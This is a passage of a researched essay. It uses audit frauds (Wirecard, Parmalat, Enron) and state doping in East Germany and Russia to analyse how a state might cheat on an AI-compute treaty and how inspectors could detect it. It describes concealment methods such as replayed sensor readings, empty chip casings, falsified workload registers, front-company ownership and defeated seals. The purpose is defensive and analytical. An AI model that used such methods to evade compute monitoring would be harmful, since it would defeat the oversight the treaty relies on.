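Informants can mislead inspectors, and so can the organisation under inspection. For example, a company that claims money it doesn't have must give its auditor false proof that the money exists.

If a company reports €10 million in a bank account, the auditor asks the bank, and the bank replies with the balance. This external confirmation is good evidence because the bank has no reason to lie. But the auditor sees only a letter, and if the company can write it, choose who answers or intercept the post, the letter adds no evidence beyond the company's own claim. International auditing standards therefore require auditors to keep control of their confirmation requests.

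### Wirecard's money in Asia

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments. It said that in countries where it had no licence, partner firms processed payments for customers it sent them and owed it a share of the fees. It booked most of this business through three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. On paper, the Asian business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

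Wirecard said the partners paid most of this money into escrow accounts, where a trustee held it as security against refunds and penalties. The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, an accounting company in Singapore, which supposedly kept the money at OCBC, a bank there. So most of the profit never appeared as cash in Wirecard's own accounts.

Wirecard's auditor, EY, nearly discovered the fraud in 2016, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). EY asked the trustee, Citadelle, to confirm the balances for the end of 2015, when the accounts supposedly held about €150 million. Citadelle's director replied in writing that it held no money for Wirecard. When EY asked for an explanation, Wirecard's head of accounting said that the trustee had meant "direct cash" rather than "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow.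 Citadelle confirmed the €150 million the same day.

EY had received a true answer and then let the audited company change it. It never asked OCBC for documents, and has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee, Citadelle. But bank secrecy protects the account holder, who can usually waive it. EY could have asked Citadelle to authorise the bank to reply, and a refusal would have been a warning.

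The later confirmations were forgeries. Prosecutors quoted in Singapore Law Watch's *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* said that the Wirecard board member Jan Marsalek sent Citadelle's director draft wording for the letters in March 2016. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, told a Munich court that he had forged bank statements and balance confirmations, which Citadelle then sent to EY. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) lists 13 false letters from 2016 to 2018, and The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026) reports that they covered nearly €1.1 billion. In January 2026 a Singapore court sentenced the director to 10 years in prison and a British businessman who had helped him to six and a half years.

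EY approved Wirecard's accounts for almost a decade. An investigator for the German parliament found that EY had relied on executives' verbal assurances and had checked the Asian revenue only through letters from Wirecard's partners and the trustee. The investigator listed about 11 missed chances to uncover the fraud, according to an anonymous source in BNN Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*. EY says it was deceived and that its auditors acted professionally and in good faith.

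### Insiders, reporters and short sellers

The Financial Times (FT) began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In 2016 short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, published a report accusing the company of crimes including money laundering. In 2018 Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, pursued a colleague's suspicions about forged contracts. Headquarters took over the internal inquiry, and the documents reached the FT, which published its first articles on them in January 2019.

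The German financial regulator, BaFin, acted against the accusers. In February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two FT journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. The suspicion was understandable, because short sellers gain from bad news whether or not it is true. But BaFin left the examination of Wirecard's accounts to a small private body, which hadn't finished when the company collapsed in June 2020.

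In October 2019 the FT published internal Wirecard spreadsheets that named 34 customers of one partner. FT reporters had contacted the customers directly. Eight had closed before the dates of their recorded payments, and 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels for groups of real customers. Its supervisory board then hired another large accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate.

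### What KPMG could not confirm

KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes a six-month investigation in which KPMG did not receive most of the evidence it requested. KPMG started on 31 October 2019. In the same quarter Citadelle, the trustee, ended its work for Wirecard, and it no longer answered requests. KPMG never received bank statements for the escrow accounts, so the only evidence for about €1 billion of supposed payments from 2016 to 2018 was Citadelle's letters. It could trace only €85 million, about 8% of the total, to accounts at Wirecard's own bank. It also asked for the identities of the real customers behind the FT's 34 names but never received them.

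The exact match between Wirecard's books and the trustee's letters proved nothing, because each quarter the accountants had entered whatever total the letter gave.

For December 2019, Wirecard supplied more than 200 million payment records, and their totals also matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%. By April 2020, KPMG had found no reason to doubt the records, though it warned that its checks were unfinished. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported in September 2026 that the presiding judge in Munich saw no sign that the partner business had ever existed. If he is right, the records were fabricated or came from somewhere else, and comparing them with the partners' statements could not have revealed this.

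Wirecard said a new trustee had moved the escrow money to two banks in the Philippines. KPMG visited in March 2020, and an employee at one branch said the accounts held money for Wirecard. EY then received letters confirming this and passed scans to KPMG. KPMG wanted confirmation directly from the department at each bank that handles such requests, but the pandemic delayed it.

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenues existed. Wirecard told investors in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts. Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) claimed that the revenues had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. Wirecard's former head of accounting has since admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested about a €50 million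 payment, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). He denied any part in the wider fraud.

An ordinary check with the banks finally exposed the fraud in June 2020, when the Philippine banks told EY that the documents were false. Fortune (2020) reported that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever held an escrow account there. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review Report* records that Wirecard announced on 22 June that the €1.9 billion was missing. The company filed for insolvency three days later.

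### Trials and lawsuits up to 2026

Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022. He says he believed the money was real, and that Marsalek, who vanished in 2020, stole it with others. Bellenhaus, a co-defendant who has largely confirmed the charges, called the figures "synthetic fictions". finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 no document had proved Braun's involvement beyond doubt, and that the insolvency administrator had found no trace of the money. The judges plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, but the date may slip, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*.

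Investors have recovered little. In November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ranked deceived shareholders behind ordinary creditors, so they have no prospect of sharing in the roughly €650 million that remains, as Haufe's *Wirecard* explains. In October 2026 the same court kept claims against EY out of the investors' joint test case, dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reported, but shareholders can still sue EY separately.

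The lead plaintiff's lawyers in those suits acknowledge in Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026) that EY is liable only if it intentionally caused harm in a way that offends public policy, though they think they can prove this. If the courts hold to that standard, an auditor who was merely careless would owe investors nothing. Separately, the German audit watchdog fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies.

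### Parmalat's bank letter

The Italian dairy company Parmalat deceived its auditors in a simpler way. Its subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, Bonlat, claimed to hold €3.95 billion at Bank of America. Bonlat's auditor, the Italian branch of Grant Thornton, wrote to the bank for confirmation, but reportedly sent the request through Parmalat's own post, so the bank never saw it. In March 2003 the auditor received a reply that Parmalat staff had forged with a scanned copy of the bank's logo. In December Bank of America said that the account didn't exist, and Parmalat was insolvent within days.

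Parmalat impersonated an honest third party, and its auditor would have exposed this by using an address it had found independently. That check would not have helped with Wirecard, whose third party, Citadelle, was real and did send the false letters. To catch that kind of lie, an auditor has to ask why the firm holds the money at all. KPMG found no evidence that Wirecard had ever assessed Citadelle's reliability.

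Italian law already required listed companies to change their auditor after nine years. Deloitte replaced Grant Thornton as Parmalat's main auditor in 1999, but Grant Thornton continued to audit Bonlat, where the false account was.

### Enron's real assets

Enron, whose collapse destroyed its auditor Arthur Andersen, mostly had real power plants, pipelines and shares, but it misstated their value and who bore the risk. It did this through special-purpose entities, companies set up for one narrow task, such as owning a power plant.

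Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave the debts of an entity it had set up out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and put in at least 3% of its assets. In one entity, Chewco, more than half of the supposed outside money was backed by cash from an Enron partnership. Other entities promised to cover Enron's losses on its investments, but they held mainly Enron's own shares. When the shares and the investments fell together, these entities could not keep their promises. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts, which cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million and added more than $600 million to its debt for 2000.

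Andersen knew about many of these entities and had advised on some. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. When one of its specialists objected to some of the accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. The fees gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy, though they don't prove that it ignored problems for money. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

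### What a state could misreport

A state that cheats on an AI treaty would want to hide chips, but hiding them can require the same kind of false proof that companies use to claim assets they don't have. If the state moves 2,000 chips from a declared site to an undeclared one, the declared site must still appear to hold them. If it uses declared chips for forbidden training, it has to fill the workload register with permitted jobs that never ran, much as Wirecard filled its books with fake sales.

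| Evidence | How the host could falsify it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Empty casings, or chips counted at two sites | Random counts, seals |
| Workload register | Permitted jobs that never ran | Re-running declared work |
| Sensor readings | Invented data, or a replay of an innocent day | Sensors that the inspectors own |
| Ownership records | Chips listed under a front company | Tracing who decides what the chips run |
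| Inspectors' report | Inspectors whom the host chose or pays | Random assignment, a common fund |

The fourth row is Enron's method. If a treaty limited the number of chips each developer could use, a developer at its limit could put 10,000 more in the name of a nominally independent company and rent them back. A physical count would not reveal this, because every chip would be in its recorded location.

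In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other engineers rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't. The researchers made these changes together, so it's unclear which mattered most. The IAEA doesn't take fees from the sites it visits, but a state can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 with several of the most experienced.

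Advance notice ruined the audits of Phar-Mor, an American drugstore chain that collapsed in 1992. Its auditors watched staff count the stock in four of about 300 stores, and told the company months ahead which four. Phar-Mor kept those counts honest and inflated others. If it had inflated the stock at half its stores, four surprise visits would have found at least one of them with a probability of

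1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.94

With the same advance notice, a state could truck chips from one site to the next, and inspectors might count them twice. Governments may resist surprise visits to data centres that also do military work.

Wirecard also benefited from being a national success. It joined Germany's main share index in 2018, and BaFin cited the company's importance to the economy when it banned short selling of Wirecard shares. Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke in support of its plans in China during a visit to Beijing in September 2019. None of this shows that anyone knowingly protected a fraud. But a government would probably have stronger reasons to defend its leading AI developer than Germany had to defend Wirecard, so a treaty shouldn't leave each country to inspect its own companies.

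### Inspectors' own sensors, seals and counts

As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, a better classifier can't help if the operator forges the chip's readings or replays old ones. Stuxnet, a sabotage program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, used replayed readings at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. One version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and played them in a loop to the control system during its attack.

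Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own probe (an earlier section covers how well such probes work), but Gargiulo and Kulp say that this requires physical access, protection against tampering and probably a permanent presence on site. Because the host will also worry about its secrets, Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have vetted. They list the sensors and the tamper-proof enclosures among the things that engineers still have to design or identify. Until both exist, inspectors could test for replayed readings by ordering a short job at a random moment and checking that it shows up.

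Seals are meant to show whether anyone has opened a rack or a sensor box since the last visit. They are cheap, and nuclear inspectors have used them for decades. But Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 244 kinds of seal and defeated all of them with simple tools, usually within minutes. The team had practised, and it thought inspectors who knew what to look for could catch many of these attacks. Even an intact seal does not show what the chips inside are computing.

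In a physical count, inspectors find missing chips by picking serial numbers from the register and looking for the chips. They find undeclared chips by picking chips on the floor and checking them against the register. Neither method finds chips at an undeclared site.

An empty casing could pass a visual count, so inspectors might also time the site at work. If a task should keep 10,000 chips busy for 10 minutes and only 8,000 are there, it takes

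10 × 10,000 / 8,000 = 12.5 minutes

The inspectors would have to cut the site's outside connections first, or hidden chips elsewhere could do part of the test's computation. The test also shows only that the chips are there when it is run, so they could be moved the next day.

Re-running jobs from the register exposes entries whose recorded results don't follow from the recorded code and data. This goes further than KPMG's comparison of payment records, which checked one set of claims against another. Baker and colleagues warn, however, that an operator could write code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. An operator might, for example, overstate how long a job took. Suppose the register lists a job at 10,000 chip-hours, but the operator ran a more efficient version that took 8,000 and produced the same result. The re-run would confirm the result, and the operator could use the other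 2,000 chip-hours for something else. To detect this, inspectors need their own estimate of how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

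## State-run doping in East Germany and Russia

East Germany and Russia falsified drug tests in laboratories they ran, which international sport partly relied on to catch dopers. Wirecard needed an accomplice in Singapore to sign false letters, but a government that runs the testing laboratory can write the false result itself. Of all the older cases, these two most resemble cheating on an AI treaty, because in each a state used its scientists, officials and security service to break rules it had publicly accepted.

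### State Plan 14.25

East German sports doctors began giving athletes steroids in 1966, and the medals that followed brought prestige to a country of 17 million people. By 1974, international championships were starting to test for steroids. On 23 October that year, a commission of the ruling party approved a secret plan to keep doping athletes without them failing the tests. The plan put the state's sports medical service in charge of the drugs and called for research into new substances and ways to avoid detection abroad. The research was called State Plan 14.25, which became a name for the whole programme.

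*Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) reports that East Germany gave drugs each year to more than 2,000 athletes preparing for international events. *Staatsdoping im DDR-Leistungssport* (Spitzer and Bley, 2026) puts the total at up to 15,000 athletes, most of them minors. Coaches often told athletes that the pills were vitamins. The secret police, the Stasi, guarded the programme with more than 1,000 informants and spies.

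The International Olympic Committee (IOC) had accredited the laboratory at Kreischa, near Dresden, but the government used it mainly to keep athletes from failing tests elsewhere. After the shot-putter Ilona Slupianek tested positive in Helsinki in 1977, every athlete had to give a urine sample a few days before leaving for an event with drug tests. Kreischa telephoned the results to Berlin in code, and officials kept home those who would have failed. By 1989 doctors could predict how fast a drug would leave an athlete's body. That year four star swimmers were over the limit shortly before the European championships in Bonn, but officials were confident that all four would be under it when they competed.

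East Germany used its own accredited laboratory at Kreischa to check whether its athletes would pass drug tests abroad. Franke and Berendonk found that after 1977 no international laboratory reported a positive result for any of the East German athletes on steroids. The foreign laboratories may have tested accurately, but they received samples only from athletes whom Kreischa had already cleared.

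East Germany also had an official inside the control system: Manfred Höppner, deputy head of its sports medical service, who sat on international anti-doping committees. When the IOC began planning a test for testosterone, he warned his government. Scientists met in Leipzig in June 1981 to discuss alternatives, and had a way around the test by 1982, before the IOC introduced it. In 1984 Höppner told the Stasi that he would be transporting the samples from a weightlifting competition and would swap the East Germans' urine on the way. Two weeks later he reported that the swap had produced negative results.

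### A defector and a surviving copy

In the late 1970s a young East German sprinter fled to the West with some of her "vitamin pills", and a West German laboratory identified them as Oral-Turinabol, the steroid that East Germany used most. The evidence was good and the press reported her story widely, but the IOC and the other sports authorities chose not to act. The earlier estimates of how soon a secret AI project would leak leave out the risk that nobody acts on the leak.

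Surprise tests outside competitions might have caught athletes before their drugs had cleared. Berendonk, a former Olympic discus finalist, had called for such tests, but sports bodies waited almost two decades to introduce them. After they did so in 1989, the world's best results in women's throwing events dropped. The 1996 Olympic shot-put champion would have finished sixth in 1980. The tests probably contributed, but East Germany's programme collapsed at about the same time, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from testing.

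The full proof came from East Germany's files, which became available only because the state had ceased to exist. Officials destroyed or removed many records after the upheaval of late 1989. The party had made sure that no copy of its 1974 decision survived, but the Stasi had made its own copy a few days earlier. Secret dissertations turned up at a military medical academy, and Höppner sold some of the most incriminating papers to the magazine *Stern*. Franke and Berendonk could draw on more than 150 documents, which detailed the drug programmes of over 400 athletes. From 1998, prosecutors charged 67 people, and courts convicted 49. Spitzer and Bley list 17 prison sentences, all of them suspended.

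### Moscow's false negatives

Two decades later, Russia had the same kind of access to a laboratory in Moscow, the only one in the country with WADA accreditation. From at least 2011 to 2015, the laboratory reported doped athletes as clean. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) described the method in its award, CAS (2020). When a first screening suggested a banned drug, an intermediary asked RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, whose sample it was. A deputy sports minister then decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory stopped its analysis, reported the sample to WADA as negative and falsified its database to match.

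Accreditation checks whether a laboratory can find drugs, as the Moscow chemists could, but not whether it reports what it finds. A treaty body that certified a state's own inspectors on technical skill alone would have the same gap.

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, foreign specialists worked in the laboratory, which made it riskier to report false results. Russian staff instead passed sample bottles at night through a hole in the wall to a neighbouring room, where others opened them and replaced the athletes' urine with clean urine. The foreigners' presence made cheating harder but did not prevent it, because nobody independent watched the bottles overnight.

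Controls outside Russia worked better. By late 2011, blood profiles had raised suspicions about 23 Russian athletes. Senior officials at the world athletics federation then took money to delay such cases, and in 2020 a French court convicted the federation's former president, Lamine Diack, of corruption. In Switzerland, the IOC also kept samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics. When it retested them with better methods from 2015 on, more athletes from Russia failed than from any other country.

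### The Stepanovs, Rodchenkov and two investigations

Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for RUSADA, first told WADA about the doping in 2010. WADA had little power to investigate at the time, and one of its staff eventually put him in touch with a German journalist. Stepanov's wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, received a two-year ban in 2013 because of her blood passport, and then secretly recorded coaches and athletes talking about drugs. German television broadcast their evidence in December 2014. As with Landis and Dürr, a test caught one athlete, who then exposed the doping system she had been part of.

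The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) appointed a commission under Richard Pound, its former president. Shortly before WADA auditors visited Moscow in December 2014, Grigory Rodchenkov, the director of the city's anti-doping laboratory, had 1,417 stored samples destroyed. Pound's report of November 2015 found widespread cheating and failures both in Russia and at the world athletics federation. WADA then declared Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, non-compliant and suspended the laboratory's accreditation.

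Rodchenkov moved to the United States, and in May 2016 *The New York Times* published his account of the false negatives and the Sochi swaps. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated for WADA and issued reports in July and December 2016. He concluded that the sports ministry had directed the scheme with help from the security service, the FSB. Rodchenkov had reason to blame his superiors, so McLaren looked for physical evidence. His experts found scratches inside the caps of supposedly tamper-proof Sochi bottles and male DNA in samples from two female ice hockey players.

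This evidence was better at exposing the scheme than at proving individual guilt. In 2018 CAS decided the Sochi cases of 39 athletes and cleared 28 of them because the evidence against each was insufficient. A treaty body might likewise become confident that a state had hidden training runs but be unable to tell which company or site was responsible.

### Two copies of a database

WADA needed the Moscow laboratory's records to prosecute individual athletes. Russia refused to hand them over for about two years, saying its Investigative Committee had sealed them as evidence in a criminal case. In October 2017 a whistle-blower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's database covering January 2012 to August 2015. It contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had neither reported nor followed up.

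WADA readmitted RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that Russia hand over the authentic data by the end of the year. Russia missed the deadline, but WADA's experts copied more than 23 terabytes of data in Moscow in January 2019. Hundreds of suspicious results in the whistle-blower's copy of the database were missing from the official one. Specialists at the University of Lausanne also found signs of back-dated files, deleted records and missing command logs.

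Some of the changes happened while WADA's team was in the building. A legal note by WADA (2021) describes fabricated messages planted in the database to suggest that Rodchenkov had invented the scheme to extort money from athletes. Without the earlier copy, WADA might still have found traces of deletion, but showing what the deleted records contained would have been much harder.

### Russia's defence and the two-year sanction

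In December 2019 WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant for four years. RUSADA disputed this before CAS, arguing that the changes to the data came from routine maintenance and unstable software, and that even if somebody had tampered with the data, the laboratory was outside its control. In its comments on the award, RUSADA (2021) complained that it had been punished for failing to do something it could not do. Other Russian parties called the penalties collective punishment and said athletes shouldn't have to prove they had no part in the affair. Russian officials have admitted failings in their testing but denied a state doping programme. In 2017 an IOC commission confirmed the manipulation but found no documentary evidence that the highest state authorities had known about or supported it.

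The CAS judges had no doubt about the tampering. They noted that it happened while the Investigative Committee, which answers directly to Russia's president, was supervising the laboratory. They held RUSADA liable even for what others had done, because otherwise any government could sabotage testing and let its national agency plead innocence. An AI treaty would need the same rule, so that a government could not escape liability by blaming a private company, or an agency by blaming the army.

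The judges nevertheless cut the period to two years, on grounds of proportionality. Russian athletes not otherwise banned could compete at the Olympics and world championships, but without their flag or anthem. The penalties covered the Games in Tokyo and Beijing but not Paris in 2024 (Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'*). The head of USADA, Travis Tygart, called the outcome weak and "watered-down". WADA said the judges hadn't fully explained the reduction. It did not appeal, because the Swiss court that hears such appeals considers only limited, mostly procedural questions (Sport Resolutions' *WADA confirms it did not appeal CAS decision regarding Russian Anti-Doping Agency*). RUSADA rejected the findings on tampering but also declined to appeal.

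The data still proved useful. By late 2023 more than 220 sanctions had followed from the affair, the broadcaster eNCA reported.

### RUSADA's standing in 2026

The CAS sanctions ran out in December 2022, yet RUSADA remains non-compliant. A September 2022 audit found that Russian sports law conflicted with the World Anti-Doping Code. RUSADA objected that it couldn't pass laws, and the dispute went to CAS. Russia changed the law in June 2026, almost four years after the audit, and the two sides settled the case, according to RIA Novosti's *Дегтярев рассказал, когда WADA полностью восстановит РУСАДА* (2026).

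WADA now accepts the law but wants to audit RUSADA in Moscow first. In late November, Reuters' *Doping-Trust in Russian anti-doping system remains 'very limited', WADA chief says* quoted WADA's president, Witold Bańka, as saying he couldn't send a team to a city where drones were landing. Russian officials say the visit would be safe. Treaty inspectors could face the same obstacle, because governments most want inspections when relations are bad.

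The Russian newspaper Sport-Express, in *У ВАДА больше нет претензий к законам России*, considers Russia's continued exclusion political and contrasts it with WADA's patience towards India and Kenya, which have many doping cases. The comparison is weak because WADA excluded Russia over falsified records, not its number of positive tests. The newspaper also reports that bank sanctions are blocking Russia's 2026 contribution to WADA of about $1.44 million.

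The two sides also describe the remaining penalties differently. Russia's sports minister said in February that the CAS sanctions no longer applied (Championat's *«На рабочем уровне». Дегтярёв рассказал о текущих взаимоотношениях России с ВАДА*). A list in Mehr News Agency's *آژانس مبارزه با دوپینگ روسیه همچنین در فهرست سیاه وادا است* still includes a ban on the Russian flag at the Olympics until RUSADA complies. The IOC separately suspended the Russian Olympic Committee over sports bodies in occupied parts of Ukraine, and provisionally lifted that suspension in July.

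### What each control would look like in a treaty

The table compares how the main controls fared in the two countries.

| Control | East Germany | Russia | Counterpart in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory inside the country | Screened athletes so that they would pass abroad | Reported doped athletes as clean | A state's own auditors |
| Foreign laboratories | Received cleared or swapped samples | Found drugs in stored samples years later | Re-running jobs abroad |
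| Surprise tests | Began in 1989, as the state collapsed | Met obstruction | Unannounced site visits |
| Informants | Sports bodies ignored them | Exposed the scheme | Engineers and site staff |
| Independent copy of records | One Stasi copy survived | Revealed the tampering | Logs stored outside the state |

Surprise tests depended on the state's cooperation. After WADA suspended RUSADA, British testers took over part of its work, as UKAD announced. In June 2016 WADA reported that 736 planned tests in Russia had not taken place, and that armed security officers had threatened testers in closed cities. A treaty could count a pattern of such obstruction as a violation, as sport already does when an athlete refuses to give a sample.

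WADA was lucky to get an independent copy of the records. A treaty could build in a similar check by having each declared site send inspectors a daily hash of its workload register and raw sensor readings. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single entry produces a different code. The site would keep the data, so the hashes wouldn't expose the state's secrets. If inspectors later demanded the register for March, they could recalculate the codes and detect any changes made after the hashes were sent. The hashes wouldn't reveal an entry that was false from the start, but inspectors could check the register against the raw readings. In Moscow, screening results that staff had failed to erase contradicted their false reports.

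Inspectors would also need to get the data quickly. The Moscow records arrived about 25 months after McLaren reported that he couldn't obtain them. A state could similarly declare a data centre a crime scene or a military secret, and finish a training run long before lawyers settled whether inspectors could have access.

A powerful state can also apply pressure from inside the governing body. RBC's *WADA* notes that the IOC and governments each pay half of WADA's budget, and both have reasons to want a big sporting nation back. In 2016, WADA urged the IOC to consider excluding the whole Russian team from the Rio Olympics. The IOC left the decision to each sport's federation, and more than 100 Russians missed the Games. Two years later, WADA readmitted RUSADA although Russia hadn't given the unconditional promise of data that WADA had asked for. The United States and China would probably have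 even more influence over an AI treaty body, since either could end the treaty by leaving. Russia had less leverage because its athletes couldn't win Olympic medals outside the Olympic system, whereas an AI developer can use a secret model without anyone's permission.

An AI treaty might work better than anti-doping rules have. WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law, with no satellites, spies or power to compel witnesses. Governments monitoring an AI treaty would have intelligence agencies and could respond to a violation with trade restrictions or by resuming their own development. But a state would have more to gain from an AI system that gave it a decisive advantage than from medals, so it would probably spend more on secrecy and punish informants more harshly. The Stepanovs and Rodchenkov were able to leave Russia before they went public, but engineers on a secret military project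 might not get the chance.

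## What differs in an AI treaty, and whether AI will favour hiding or finding

Unlike spammers and card thieves, a state that signed an AI treaty would have agreed to let others check on it, as Russia did when it accepted the anti-doping rules. This consent separates such a treaty from most of the older contests, but governments have often signed arms-control agreements that allowed no inspection.

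### What consent gives inspectors

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles. To check compliance, about 30 American inspectors lived for 13 years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at the gate of a chip factory could likewise count the chips that came out without learning much about how the factory worked.

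*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyses 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties. It finds ten clauses that forbid interfering with the other party's satellites and similar intelligence tools, and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 are in treaties between two parties. In an AI treaty, a ban on concealment would make a hidden data centre a violation in itself, so inspectors who found one wouldn't have to prove what its chips had computed.

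Governments may not consent to this much monitoring. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments signed 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

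Inspectors would also benefit from the size of large data centres, which are few and take a year or more to build, whereas a spammer can replace a blocked server the same day.

### What favours the hider

Inspectors would have almost no examples to learn from. Lowd and Meek trained their spam filters on 500,000 labelled messages, but nobody has ever confirmed a violation of an AI treaty, because no such treaty exists. The first detectors would have to learn from disguises that researchers had invented. A few real cases would help only a little. Suppose a detector caught each of the first ten violators that inspectors knew about. Its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because such a detector would catch ten in a row about one time in 20:

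0.74^10 ≈ 0.05

Those ten would also be a biased sample, since inspectors would know only about violators whom something had given away.

One success might be enough for the hider. A bank that stops 90% of thefts has prevented most of its losses. If a treaty faced five separate attempts to cheat over its lifetime, and inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one got through would be

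1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

An honest state can show inspectors the training runs it carried out, but to show that it carried out no others, it has to account for all its chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this uneven burden of proof as one of the main challenges, though it also argues that verification may be workable.

### Who will make the accusation

Inspectors can find a violation and still achieve nothing if no government will act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets each member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another member's territory. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority. The council has 41 members, so blocking a request takes 31 votes. This rule strongly favours the accuser,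 yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but didn't request one.

After a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. In 2020 the staff of the convention's organisation formally held Syrian forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. This was their first such charge against a member, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. An institution can therefore accuse a state when governments hesitate, but this accusation came about three years after the attacks.

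Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude, without giving figures, that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator. Syria, which Russia protected, is the obvious example. In an AI treaty, the suspect might itself be a great power. An accuser would face retaliation alone, while every member would share the benefit. Suppose an accusation has a 76% chance of being right, exposing the cheat is worth 1 unit to each of 100 members, and the accuser loses 5 units to retaliation. The members together would gain 76 units on average, but the accuser would expect to gain 0.76 and lose 5, so each member would wait for another to make the accusation.

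A treaty between only the United States and China would avoid this problem, because neither could leave another country to make the accusation. But the accused government could easily dismiss a charge from its main rival as politically motivated.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that unusual activity on a state's chips would start an inspection without any government having to request it. The number of needless inspections would depend heavily on the threshold for these triggers. In the earlier example of 500 honest sites, a trigger that responded to every alarm would start five needless inspections a day, while one that also required a second check would start about 18 a year. Even with automatic inspections, governments would still have to decide what to do about a confirmed violation.

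### Detection against disclosure

The more inspectors can see, the more they can learn that has nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) used this tension in *Dual Use Deception* to explain why some weapons are easier to control than others. They argued that inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and would see more unrelated secrets when armies and businesses use it widely. They examined 24 military technologies, splitting some into periods as the technology changed.

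| | Few uses, so inspectors learn little else | Many uses, so inspectors could learn a lot else |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, space technology since 1970: no agreements |

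Long-range missiles show that a change in technology can make agreement easier. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted inspectors to check both, the Soviet Union refused, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre. American officials stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

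By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and militaries used satellites for much more than before. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a ban would be impossible to verify, and that disclosing information to help verify compliance could create an unacceptable risk.

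Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table the "dead zone". They expect AI to fall there because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and both will be widespread. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol.

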